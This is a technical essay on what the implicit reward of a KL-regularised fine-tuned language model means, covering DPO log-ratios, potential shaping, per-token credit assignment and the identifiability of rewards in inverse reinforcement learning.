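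Even here, the passive dynamics can include some of the costs. To apply the method to ordinary decision problems, Todorov solved for the q and p that would reproduce the original action costs. In one problem, about a machine that wears out and costs money to repair, the resulting policy performed within 1% of the best possible. But the passive dynamics no longer described only what the machine does when left alone, because they had been chosen partly to encode the cost of repairs.

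Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, locate the default in the agent. Their agent begins with a prior behaviour, which is how it would act without evaluating its options, and changing that behaviour uses resources. They assume that the resources a change requires depend only on probability, add up over successive steps, and are greater for less probable outcomes. These assumptions imply that an outcome with probability p requires −β log p resources, for some constant β. (Their β is the inverse of this one.) Averaging the extra resources over the agent's choices gives β times the KL divergence from the prior behaviour.

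The utility in their theory represents gains or losses and "not absolute levels", which is how the second reading treats the reward. β measures how short of resources the agent is. As β grows, the agent falls back on its prior behaviour, and as β approaches zero, it always picks the best option. The value of a decision problem to the agent is again β log Z. In the three-response example, this lies between the 0.416 the agent would get by following its prior behaviour and the 0.693 it would get with unlimited resources.

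They illustrate the cost with an agent that draws numbers at random and keeps the largest. More draws give a better result, but with diminishing returns. In one example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws. The agent searches until its resources run out, and an outside observer describes the result with a KL penalty. The agent does not work out the best stopping point itself, because a problem that includes its own limits would be harder to solve than the original one.

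### Values or limits

Todorov's default is what happens without intervention, and departing from it takes effort, whereas Ortega and Braun treat the default as habit, which takes thought to depart from. In both theories, the agent has no desire to stay near the default for its own sake.

A language model fits both theories poorly. Once training has changed its weights, nothing pulls it back towards its base model. Nor does it start from the reference and deliberate before each answer, and writing a harmful response takes no more computation than writing a helpful one of the same length. Developers impose the KL penalty during training. They may do so because they distrust the reward, in which case the penalty reflects a limit on their own knowledge. They may also want what the reference supplies, as Ziegler and colleagues wanted coherent text in their style tasks, and then the reference reflects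 some of their values.

The reference might produce the harmful response C only one time in a thousand because such text was rare in the training data, or because an earlier round of training had discouraged it. The log-ratio is −0.470 in both cases, although in the second, C's rarity would come from someone's preferences, already stored in the reference.

Changing β can sometimes distinguish a value from a default, because the exchange identity holds for only one value of β at a time. Suppose β falls from 1 to 0.5 while the rewards stay fixed. If B and C have equal rewards and the original reference is the default, B remains 399 times as likely as C. If the default is uniform and the reward contains the aversion to C, the ratio rises to 399², or about 159,000. With a person or an animal, an experimenter could in principle allow more time to decide and see whether the reluctance grows. The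 test is less informative for a language model, because developers already know which reference they used. Retraining with a smaller β would leave the ratio at 399 by design and would not show why the reference rarely produced C.

The amount of resources is no easier to infer from behaviour than the default, because scaling the reward and β by the same factor leaves behaviour unchanged. In Ortega and Braun's terms, an agent that cares a lot but can barely deliberate may act exactly like one that cares little and deliberates freely.

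### A reward for any pair of models

The construction also applies too broadly. Any fine-tuned model is optimal for its own implicit reward, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to any pair of models under mild conditions, mainly that both give nonzero probability to the same responses. Christian and colleagues computed such a reward between Llama and Gemma, two model families built separately by different companies.

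Swapping the two policies in the example gives implicit rewards of −0.223 for A and +0.470 for B and C, so the reference policy can also be described as the result of training the finished model to be less helpful. If a software fault scrambled some of a model's weights, the damaged model would also be optimal for some reward. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore not evidence that the developers or the model had a goal.

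Every policy fits some reward because policies and rewards have the same number of free values. A policy over n responses has n − 1 free probabilities, since they must sum to one. A reward over n responses also has n − 1 free values, once we ignore any constant added to all responses to the same prompt. Given the reference and β, each policy corresponds to exactly one such reward, so finding a reward that fits doesn't test anything about the policy.

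The objection also applies to the Bayesian account, because any two distributions with the same support differ by some likelihood ratio, whether or not there was any evidence. But the second reading doesn't require the model to have a goal. Mitchell and colleagues call the log-ratio a "behavior delta", and it is correct by definition as a record of what changed. The objection becomes a problem when someone uses that record as an explanation, saying that the model answers helpfully because it is pursuing this reward.

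An explanation of that kind has content only if it predicts something that wasn't used to compute it. One way to make such a prediction is to claim less than the full list of log-ratios. For example, the statement that training rewarded helpfulness and ignored the difference between evasion and harm uses one number where the policy has two. It implies that B and C must become rarer by the same factor, which a single measurement could disprove, and it also makes a prediction about prompts that nobody has examined yet. Another way is to use the log-ratio outside the pair of models that produced it. Mitchell and colleagues added a small model's log-ratio to the log-probabilities of a larger base model, where the algebra didn't guarantee a sensible result. The ratio between Llama and Gemma also passes this kind of test, since it is higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and Christian and colleagues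 found a difference in the same direction between separately trained reward models based on the two families.

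## Third reading: the reward describes a policy step by step

Both earlier readings treat a response as a single choice. A language model makes one choice per token, so the implicit reward can be split into a sum with one term for each token:

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t β log [π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

Here a_t is the token written at step t, and s_t is the prompt followed by all the tokens before it. If the policy is the best one under a KL penalty, each term includes both the reward for writing that token and an estimate of what will happen later in the response, which depends on the reference policy.

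### Soft values and advantages

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats writing a response as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is that text with the token added. Each token has a reward r(s, a). In practice, developers usually assign the reward model's score to the last token and no reward to the earlier ones.

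The soft value V(s) is the most that any policy can expect to earn from state s onward, after subtracting the KL penalty. It is zero once the response is finished. The value of writing token a is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′).

Choosing a token is then the same problem as choosing a whole response, with Q in place of the reward, so it has the same solution:

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),

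π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β).

One can compute V by working backwards from the end of each possible response. At the prompt, V equals β log Z(x), the prompt constant from the first section. V(s) depends on the reference's probabilities for the next token and, through Q, on its probabilities for every later token.

The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of token a.

### Potential shaping

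Researchers in reinforcement learning often add bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster, but the bonuses can change what the agent learns to do. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1 and each step forward earns a bonus of 3, so the agent gains 1 every time it steps forward and back.

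Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds the change in potential to each step's reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(If future rewards are discounted, Φ(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor.) The cyclist now loses on the way back whatever bonus it gained on the way out.

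The proof, which Klassen sets out, starts from the Bellman equation for the best policy without a KL penalty. This equation states that an action's value is its reward plus the value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract Φ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + max_a′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

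This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ as the action value. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The argument also works with a KL penalty, because lowering every Q(s, a) by Φ(s) lowers the soft value V(s) by Φ(s) too, so Q − V and π* do not change.

The potential at the end of an episode can change which ending the agent chooses. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, worth 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the starting potential is zero, and there is no discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent chooses the wrong ending. Setting the potential to zero at every ending prevents this.

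*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make the agent's policy worse.

Klassen's slides describe Φ = V* as an especially helpful potential. It makes the best achievable value zero in every state, so an agent can find the best action by looking only at the immediate reward.

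### The log-ratio at one token

Taking logarithms of the formula for π*(a|s) and substituting for Q gives the central identity of Rafailov and Hejna's paper:

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The per-token implicit reward is the training reward after potential shaping, with the soft value as the potential. It is also the advantage Q − V.

Whether the log-ratio is called an "advantage" depends on whether Q includes the β log π_ref part of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include it, so Q − V equals β log π*. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out, as this section does, so Q − V equals the log-ratio. The soft value V is the same in both versions.

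Over a complete response, each state's soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. The value at the end is zero, so

Σ_t β log [π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V(s_0).

Because the starting state s_0 is the prompt, the shaping terms reduce to a constant that is the same for every complete response to that prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two such responses, leaving only their difference in total reward. The token-level derivation therefore leads to the same DPO loss as the original one.

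The equation assumes that π* is optimal. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a policy built from any estimate f of the action values. The sum then has an extra term for each step, equal to f's estimate for that token minus both the reward and f's soft value one step later. In a partly trained model, inconsistencies between the estimates at successive tokens therefore add up in the score of the whole response.

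Every language model is consistent with some reward at the token level too. Rafailov and colleagues prove, by working backwards from the end of the text, that each reward corresponds to exactly one set of action values, given the reference and β. They conclude that a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, are always the optimal action values for some reward. Adding the same amount to all the logits in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the corresponding reward by potential shaping. The trained model therefore does not determine the timing of the reward.

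### How the reference moves credit between tokens

Suppose, in the three-response example, that the first token is either "Sorry", which completes the evasive response B, or "Sure", which leads to an ending that is either helpful (A) or harmful (C). The training reward arrives only when a response is complete. It is still 0.693 for A and 0 for B and C, with β = 1. The table uses the two reference policies from the first reading.

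| Token | Original reference | Log-ratio | Second reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.601 | +0.222 | 0.700 | +0.069 |
| "Sorry", completing B | 0.399 | −0.470 | 0.300 | −0.182 |
| Helpful ending, completing A | 0.998 | +0.001 | 0.286 | +0.442 |
| Harmful ending, completing C | 0.002 | −0.692 | 0.714 | −0.251 |

"Sure" gets no training reward, but its log-ratio is positive with both references because it makes the helpful ending possible. The original reference almost always continues helpfully after "Sure", so "Sure" gets nearly all the credit for A. The second reference usually continues harmfully, so the helpful ending gets most of it.

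A's total exceeds B's by 0.693 with both references, as the first reading requires. But the gap between "Sure" and "Sorry" is 0.692 with one reference and 0.251 with the other. The gap between two tokens can therefore depend on the reference even when they are alternatives in the same state, although the gap between two complete responses does not. Reusing per-token ratios with another base model introduces an error for the same reason.

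A token's log-ratio doesn't show how the token compares with an average one either, because the log-ratio term doesn't average to zero in states where the policy has changed. Its average is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is positive, over the trained policy's choices, and −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative, over the reference's choices.

Rafailov and colleagues use the second of these averages to explain why DPO often makes even preferred responses less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses first. This makes those responses typical of the reference, so their average implicit reward has to fall as the policy moves away from it. When the researchers trained a summarisation model this way, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. Without the initial fine-tuning, the preferred summaries' implicit rewards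 stayed above zero.

### Random environments

The value terms cancel because adding a token to a text always gives the same new text. An AI agent that uses tools or talks to a user faces a less predictable environment. When it finishes a message, the next state depends on what the tool or the user sends back. The value of an action then includes an average over the possible next states, and the identity becomes

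β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

Oh and colleagues prove that the log-ratio still equals the advantage exactly. But the sum over a trajectory, meaning everything that happens in one attempt at a task, no longer gives the total reward. The terms to be cancelled are the expected value of the next state and the actual value of the state that followed, and these generally differ. Rearranging their result gives

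Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t β log [π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V(s_0) + Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]).

The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse each new state turned out than expected. It can't be computed from the two policies alone.

For example, suppose an agent can either search for a flight or give up, the reference does each half the time, and β = 1. A search succeeds half the time and earns 2. A failed search and giving up both earn 0. Searching therefore earns 1 on average. The soft value at the start is 0.620, so the log-ratio for searching is 1 − 0.620 = 0.380. Successful and failed searches get the same score, although their rewards differ by 2, because the agent made the same decision in both.

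Xie and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is unsuitable for random environments without changes. Their conclusion assumes that people compare trajectories by total reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such people would prefer the successful search to the failed one 88% of the time, whereas the log-ratios predict an even split. But an even split would be correct if people judged the agent's decisions and ignored its luck.

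### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study people who judge in this way. The usual model assumes that people compare two segments of behaviour by the reward collected within each, called the partial return. Knox and colleagues' alternative is the regret model,

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = σ(Σ A*(σ₁) − Σ A*(σ₂)),

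where σ₁ and σ₂ are segments, σ(·) is the logistic function and A* is the advantage under the best policy without a KL penalty. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls with the sign reversed.

They illustrate the difference with two short segments from a task with a reward of −1 per step. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. One segment follows the best route and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model fitted real human preferences better than the partial return model did.

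The two models agree when the segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Comparisons of complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions, so they can't show whether labellers judge results or decisions, and DPO's loss is correct either way. The models differ for unfinished responses and for conversations in which the user's replies vary.

If people judge by regret and a developer assumes partial return, the fitted function approximates A*, and the developer will mistakenly use it as a reward. If the fit is exact, the mistake only wastes computation, since the developer runs reinforcement learning to find actions that the function already ranks correctly. The highest reward in every state is then zero, so no policy can get a total reward above zero, and taking the highest-scoring action at each step achieves zero. Using A* as the reward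 amounts to potential shaping with Φ = V*.

Errors in the fit can be more serious. Adding a constant to the score of every step does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, so the data don't determine the constant. If the constant makes the total for some loop of states positive, the agent can repeat the loop forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it would do better to continue.

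Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences that followed the regret model. Across 1,080 runs, they compared using the learned function as a reward with taking its highest-scoring action. The results differed in only 75 runs, so the mistake was usually harmless. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better. In a separate test, agents trained on the learned function learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. As a partial remedy, the researchers included steps after the task had ended, all with zero reward, in the segments being compared, which moved the highest score in each state closer to zero.

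An exact log-ratio avoids the problem of the undetermined constant. If the reward is β log(π/π_ref), with the same reference and the same β, Z equals 1 for the choice of the last token, just as it does for a whole response, because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The soft value before that token is therefore zero, and working backwards gives zero in every earlier state too. Maximising the log-ratio without the KL penalty removes this protection. In every state, at least one token has a log-ratio of zero or more, so a longer response can keep adding to its score as a loop would, even though text never returns to an earlier state.

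Knox and colleagues also use the regret model to explain why it can be correct to train a chatbot to maximise the reward of its next reply and ignore the rest of the conversation, as developers commonly do. This would be short-sighted if the learned function were a reward. But if it is an advantage, it already includes the effect of later turns, so choosing the best next reply is correct.

Their advantage differs slightly from the one in the log-ratio. It depends on the best future under the labeller's own reward, and the labeller knows nothing about π_ref, whereas the log-ratio uses the best future under a KL penalty. The difference cancels for complete responses to the same prompt, but a labeller judging half a response may expect a different continuation from the one π_ref makes likely.

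### Credit assignment

For some purposes, such as finding where a response went wrong, an advantage is more useful than a reward. A reward that arrives only at the end is little help in locating the mistake. In the example, the log-ratios for the harmful response are +0.222 for "Sure" and −0.692 for the ending, which correctly places the mistake in the ending.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on comparisons of whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the job from entry level to management. The per-token log-ratios changed noticeably at both errors and little elsewhere. Two further examples gave similar results. The researchers call the evidence qualitative, and three examples are too few to show how often the method fails.

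They also tested the identity through search. The value terms imply that the log-probability of an unfinished text under π* already includes the value of its best continuations. Keeping the most probable partial texts at each step should therefore work like a search guided by a separate value model. When the search kept five partial texts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-preferred ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often than with ordinary generation. Keeping more than five produced much longer and worse summaries, which the researchers attribute to over-optimisation of the learned reward.

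The larger body of evidence comes from Oh and colleagues, who scored the actions of AI agents with the log-ratio between a publicly released model and its base model. An agent made eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks of tool use and customer service, and they used the log-ratio to select one. With Qwen3.5-9B, the selected attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for all attempts and 54.9% for those selected by the best of three trained reward models. A perfect selector would have reached 67.5%.

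These figures are somewhat inflated because, for each setting, the researchers chose the best of 25 ways to combine token scores. With one method for all settings, the log-ratio still had the best average rank for selecting attempts, but a proprietary language model used as a judge was better at predicting whether an attempt would succeed.

The log-ratio also predicted success more accurately than either model's log-probability alone, on average across eight tests. In one conversation, for example, an agent correctly refused to cancel a booking. Its tool calls had low probability under the trained model, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary language, but the base model assigned them even lower probability, so their log-ratios were positive.

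The theory behind this use is less secure than the results. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check whether a released model is close to the optimum. Many training methods also have no explicit KL penalty and instead limit how much each update can change a token's probability. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy whose probabilities all stay within a small factor of the reference's has a small KL divergence from it. But a policy can be close to the reference without having the exponential form from which the identity follows.

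A controlled experiment removed some of this uncertainty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games themselves, so they knew the true reference, and used the log-ratio to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where moves always have the intended effect, the chosen attempt was successful every time. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, this method did better than random selection but much worse than perfect selection. The theory predicts this difference because the log-ratio doesn't account for whether a move happened to go as intended.

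The choice of reference also mattered in Sokoban. When the researchers replaced the true reference with Qwen2.5-3B, the base model from which the instruction-tuned version came, the log-ratio beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. A reference made by averaging the weights of the base model and the final model recovered about 60% of the lost performance. In FrozenLake, all three references did about equally well.

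## What behaviour and comparisons can identify

In the Sokoban experiment, Oh and colleagues knew the true reference because they had trained the model themselves. An outsider might have only the finished model, or only a record of people's choices between responses. Even unlimited data of either kind leaves part of the reward undetermined, and the undetermined part depends on the kind of data.

### Matching data to uses

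Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe both data and uses as functions of a reward. A data source f takes the true reward and gives what a learner would eventually observe, such as a policy or a table of choice probabilities. A use g takes a reward and gives what a developer wants from it, such as the best policy. Two rewards are in the same class under f if f(r₁) = f(r₂), because no amount of that data could separate them. The data are sufficient for the use if

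f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, the data must divide rewards into classes at least as fine as the use requires. For example, someone who knows only that A is the best of the three responses can build a model that always answers with A. That is not enough to compute the best policy under a KL penalty, which depends on how much better A is.

The table gives their main results, leaving aside states that the agent can never reach.

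| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action in each state, with no penalty | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | An agent always answers with A. B could be better or worse than C. |
| A policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes | With β = 1, an agent chooses A twice as often as B. A's total reward is ln 2 higher, but the split between tokens is unknown. |
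| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | A constant added to every total, and the timing of the reward | People choose A over B two times in three. The gap is ln 2, but the level is unknown. |
| Noisy choices between fragments of any length | Nothing, for steps that can happen | People choose a single step over no step two times in three. The step's reward is ln 2. |
| Noiseless choices between complete trajectories | At least the timing, the level and the scale | People always choose A over B and B over C. The sizes of the gaps are unknown. |

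The first row needs an extra assumption. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward fits any agent, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Skalse and colleagues exclude this reward by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least occasionally, so any action it never takes must be worse.

Noisy choices are more informative than noiseless ones because the error rate shows the size of the gap between the options. Noiseless choices give only the order of the options, which doesn't determine whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. They may therefore not be enough to find the best policy in a random environment. But this advantage of noisy choices depends on the noise following the Bradley–Terry form exactly, with a known scale. The result for complete trajectories also allows comparisons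 between different starting states, but labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

How reward is divided among outcomes matters for agents that use tools. In the earlier example, a flight search succeeded half the time and earned a reward of 2 when it succeeded. A reward of 1 for every search, successful or not, would produce the same policy. But if the success rate rose to 90%, searching would be worth 1.8 under the first reward and still 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward can depend on the outcome, a learned reward that fits the old environment perfectly can imply any value for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. This problem does not arise when a model only writes text, because each token has one possible outcome.

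### From an entropy bonus to a KL penalty

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for the second row. Suppose an agent maximises a reward f plus β times the entropy of its policy, and discounts future rewards by a factor γ. The rewards for which a policy π is optimal are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

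where v can be any function of the state. Whichever v the observer picks turns out to be the agent's soft value under the resulting reward. A count of unknowns shows why this much freedom remains. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk values, but a policy has only n(k − 1) free probabilities. The difference is n, one for each value of v.

Their theorem does not mention reference policies, but a short derivation extends it to a KL penalty. Under the second reading, a KL penalty turned out to be an entropy bonus plus a second reward, β log π_ref. Substituting r + β log π_ref for f gives

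r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Behaviour determines the left side up to potential shaping. To find r, the observer must subtract β log π_ref, which requires knowing both β and the reference policy.

If both are known, the reward of a complete response is again the implicit reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Neither behaviour nor comparisons of responses to the same prompt can then determine that constant.

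### When β or the reference is unknown

An observer who knows the reference but not β lacks only the scale of the reward, because the policy depends only on r/β. The observer can still predict what would happen if the developer halved the penalty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that a wrong weight on an entropy bonus does no harm either.

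The scale β matters for predicting people's choices. In the three-response example, the trained policy and the reference imply that A's reward exceeds B's by 0.693β. If β were 0.1, people would choose A over B 52% of the time, and if it were 10, they would choose A 99.9% of the time. An observer who doesn't know β also can't weigh this reward against a second one, such as a penalty for long answers.

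An unknown sampling temperature causes a larger error. Suppose the developer samples at a temperature of 0.5. If we treat each response as a single choice, this squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so B would be 399² times as likely as C, rather than 399 times. An observer who mistook the sampling probabilities for the trained ones and divided them by the reference probabilities would conclude, with β = 1, that B's reward was 5.99 higher than C's, when the two are equal.

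If the reference is unknown, the exchange identity implies that any reward can fit the policy. If an approximate reference gives every response a log-probability within δ of the true one, the error in any reward gap is at most 2βδ. But an error of 0.01 per token could add up to 3 over 300 tokens, and the error in the gap could then be as large as 6β.

A smaller β reduces this error but makes rare responses rarer. In the example with β = 0.1, the policy would produce C about once in 615,000 responses. An observer who can read the model's probabilities avoids this problem, but one who has only samples must first estimate the policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines how errors in that estimate carry over into the reward.

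Comparisons give r without the reference policy, so subtracting r from β log π gives β log π_ref up to a constant for each prompt. If labellers split evenly between B and C but the trained model writes B 399 times as often as C, the reference policy must also favour B over C by 399 to 1.

Two policies trained on the same reward from the same unknown reference, with different values of β, would also be enough. By the formula for the best policy,

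log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] = r(x, y) (1/β₂ − 1/β₁) + a prompt constant.

The reference policy cancels. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, the left side is 0.693 higher for A than for B or C, which equals the difference in reward.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a language model's reward from its outputs. They trained a model under a KL penalty to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired its continuations with those of the baseline model and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward, treating the trained model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair.

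This procedure estimates the implicit reward. Given two texts, one from each model, the odds that the first came from the trained model are

[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] / [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)],

with the baseline as π_ref. If the fitted reward could take any form, the best fit would therefore be log(π/π_ref)/α plus a prompt constant, where α is a temperature parameter that Bou and colleagues fixed in advance. In practice, they used a weighted sum of text features.

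They estimated a range of plausible weights and used its width to measure how ambiguous the reward was. The range narrowed as they added data, but because they fixed α and the baseline beforehand, its width doesn't reflect any uncertainty about β or the reference. That did little harm in this experiment, where they had trained the model themselves. Retraining the baseline on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier did. An auditor who had to guess the baseline could get an equally narrow range around the wrong reward.

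### A second expert

Cao and colleagues also asked whether a second agent, or expert, could remove the freedom in v. Suppose two experts have the same reward but act in environments with different dynamics or discount factors. Their formula applies to both, so for every state and action

β log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = β log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)].

The observer knows everything in these equations except v₁ and v₂. If the environments differ enough, the equations either determine the reward up to a single constant or have no solution. If they have no solution, the experts do not share a reward, or at least one of them is not optimal.

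In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a computable test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant. With n states, the equations have 2n unknowns. At most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent, because the constant can never be determined. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

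The condition always fails if part of the state changes independently of the agent, as the weather does. A bonus for windy days doesn't affect the agent's decisions, so no number of experts could reveal it. A prompt constant is similar, because a model doesn't choose its prompts.

A reward that has not been fully identified can still be useful in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that it transfers if observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. In a grid world with wind, adding experts beyond four provided no more information, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under new wind patterns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification, but the reward still transferred to a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. Knowing that the reward was a weighted sum of three known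 quantities made it fully identifiable.

### A reversed reward that nearly fits

All these results assume that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much can go wrong when the observer has only samples from those policies.

In their example, an agent moves between states 0 and 1 and has two actions. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whichever action the agent takes, so it chooses between the actions at random. It would do the same if state 1 earned −1 instead of 1.

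In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + δ. The rank condition holds for any δ above zero, so exact knowledge of both policies would identify the reward. But if δ is 0.05, the agent takes that action 48.8% of the time with the true reward and 51.2% of the time with the reversed one. The observer would need to see about 1,900 visits to state 0 for this difference to reach two standard errors. With less data, a learner could easily infer the reversed reward.

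The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can either stay there or move to state 1. An agent trained on the true reward moves 79% of the time at each step, while one trained on the reversed reward stays 96% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, the second agent scores about 4.81 less than the best possible score of 16.2. (The paper's printed transition rule gives a shortfall of about 1.1. Making state 1 permanent reproduces the published figure, so the printed rule probably contains a misprint.)

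Each reward can be treated as a point in space. The rewards that fit one expert form a flat surface through the true reward, and moving along that surface adds a shaping term for that expert's environment. With two experts, the true reward lies where their surfaces meet. If the surfaces are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the meeting point a long way.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to surfaces of any dimension. The first principal angle is always zero because both surfaces contain the direction that adds a constant to every reward. The second, θ₂, determines how much errors grow. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then in any new environment a policy trained on it falls short under the true reward by at most

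ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ depend on the regularisation, the range of rewards and the environments. The rank condition checks only that θ₂ is not zero. In the example with δ = 0.05, θ₂ is about 1.9 degrees, and 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 3,800. Raising δ to 0.75, the largest value allowed, gives an angle of about 36 degrees and a factor of about 11.

The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of experts than for predicting the error, because the other constants can be enormous. With an entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially as the bonus shrinks and the experts become more predictable. The predicted pattern still appeared in a grid world where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds gave a larger θ₂, and the learned rewards transferred better to a south wind and to a version with no wind and rearranged controls.

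Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments with very similar dynamics. This assumes that the observer models the expert's own environment correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that nearly all models of behaviour are sensitive to errors in the assumed dynamics or discount factor, but suggested that small errors would have small effects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later showed that even a small error in either can cause a large error in the learned reward.

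### Two policies from two references

The experts in these studies differ in their environments, not their reference policies. When a language model writes a response, the environment only adds each token to the text, whatever the reference. If the dynamics and discount factor are the same, the rank of Rolland and colleagues' matrix is at most n, short of the required 2n − 1. Training from more references therefore can't show how the reward is divided among tokens, because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for every reference.

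A second reference can, however, test whether the reward is independent of the reference. The test follows from the inverted formula in the first section. Suppose a developer trains π₁ and π₂ on the same reward from known references ρ₁ and ρ₂, with penalties β₁ and β₂. If both policies are optimal, then

β₁ log [π₁(y|x)/ρ₁(y|x)] − β₂ log [π₂(y|x)/ρ₂(y|x)] = β₂ log Z₂(x) − β₁ log Z₁(x).

The right side is the same for every response to a prompt, so the two implicit rewards must differ by the same constant for every response to that prompt. The two references used under the first reading meet this condition, since switching between them changes the implicit rewards of A, B and C by the same amount, 0.288.

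If the values of β are unknown, the gaps in log-ratio between responses must still be proportional, with the same positive factor for every prompt. Two responses to one prompt are not enough to check this, because a single pair of positive gaps always fits some factor. The test also needs complete responses and a predictable environment, because log-ratios for single tokens and total log-ratios for agents in random environments depend on the reference even when both policies are optimal.

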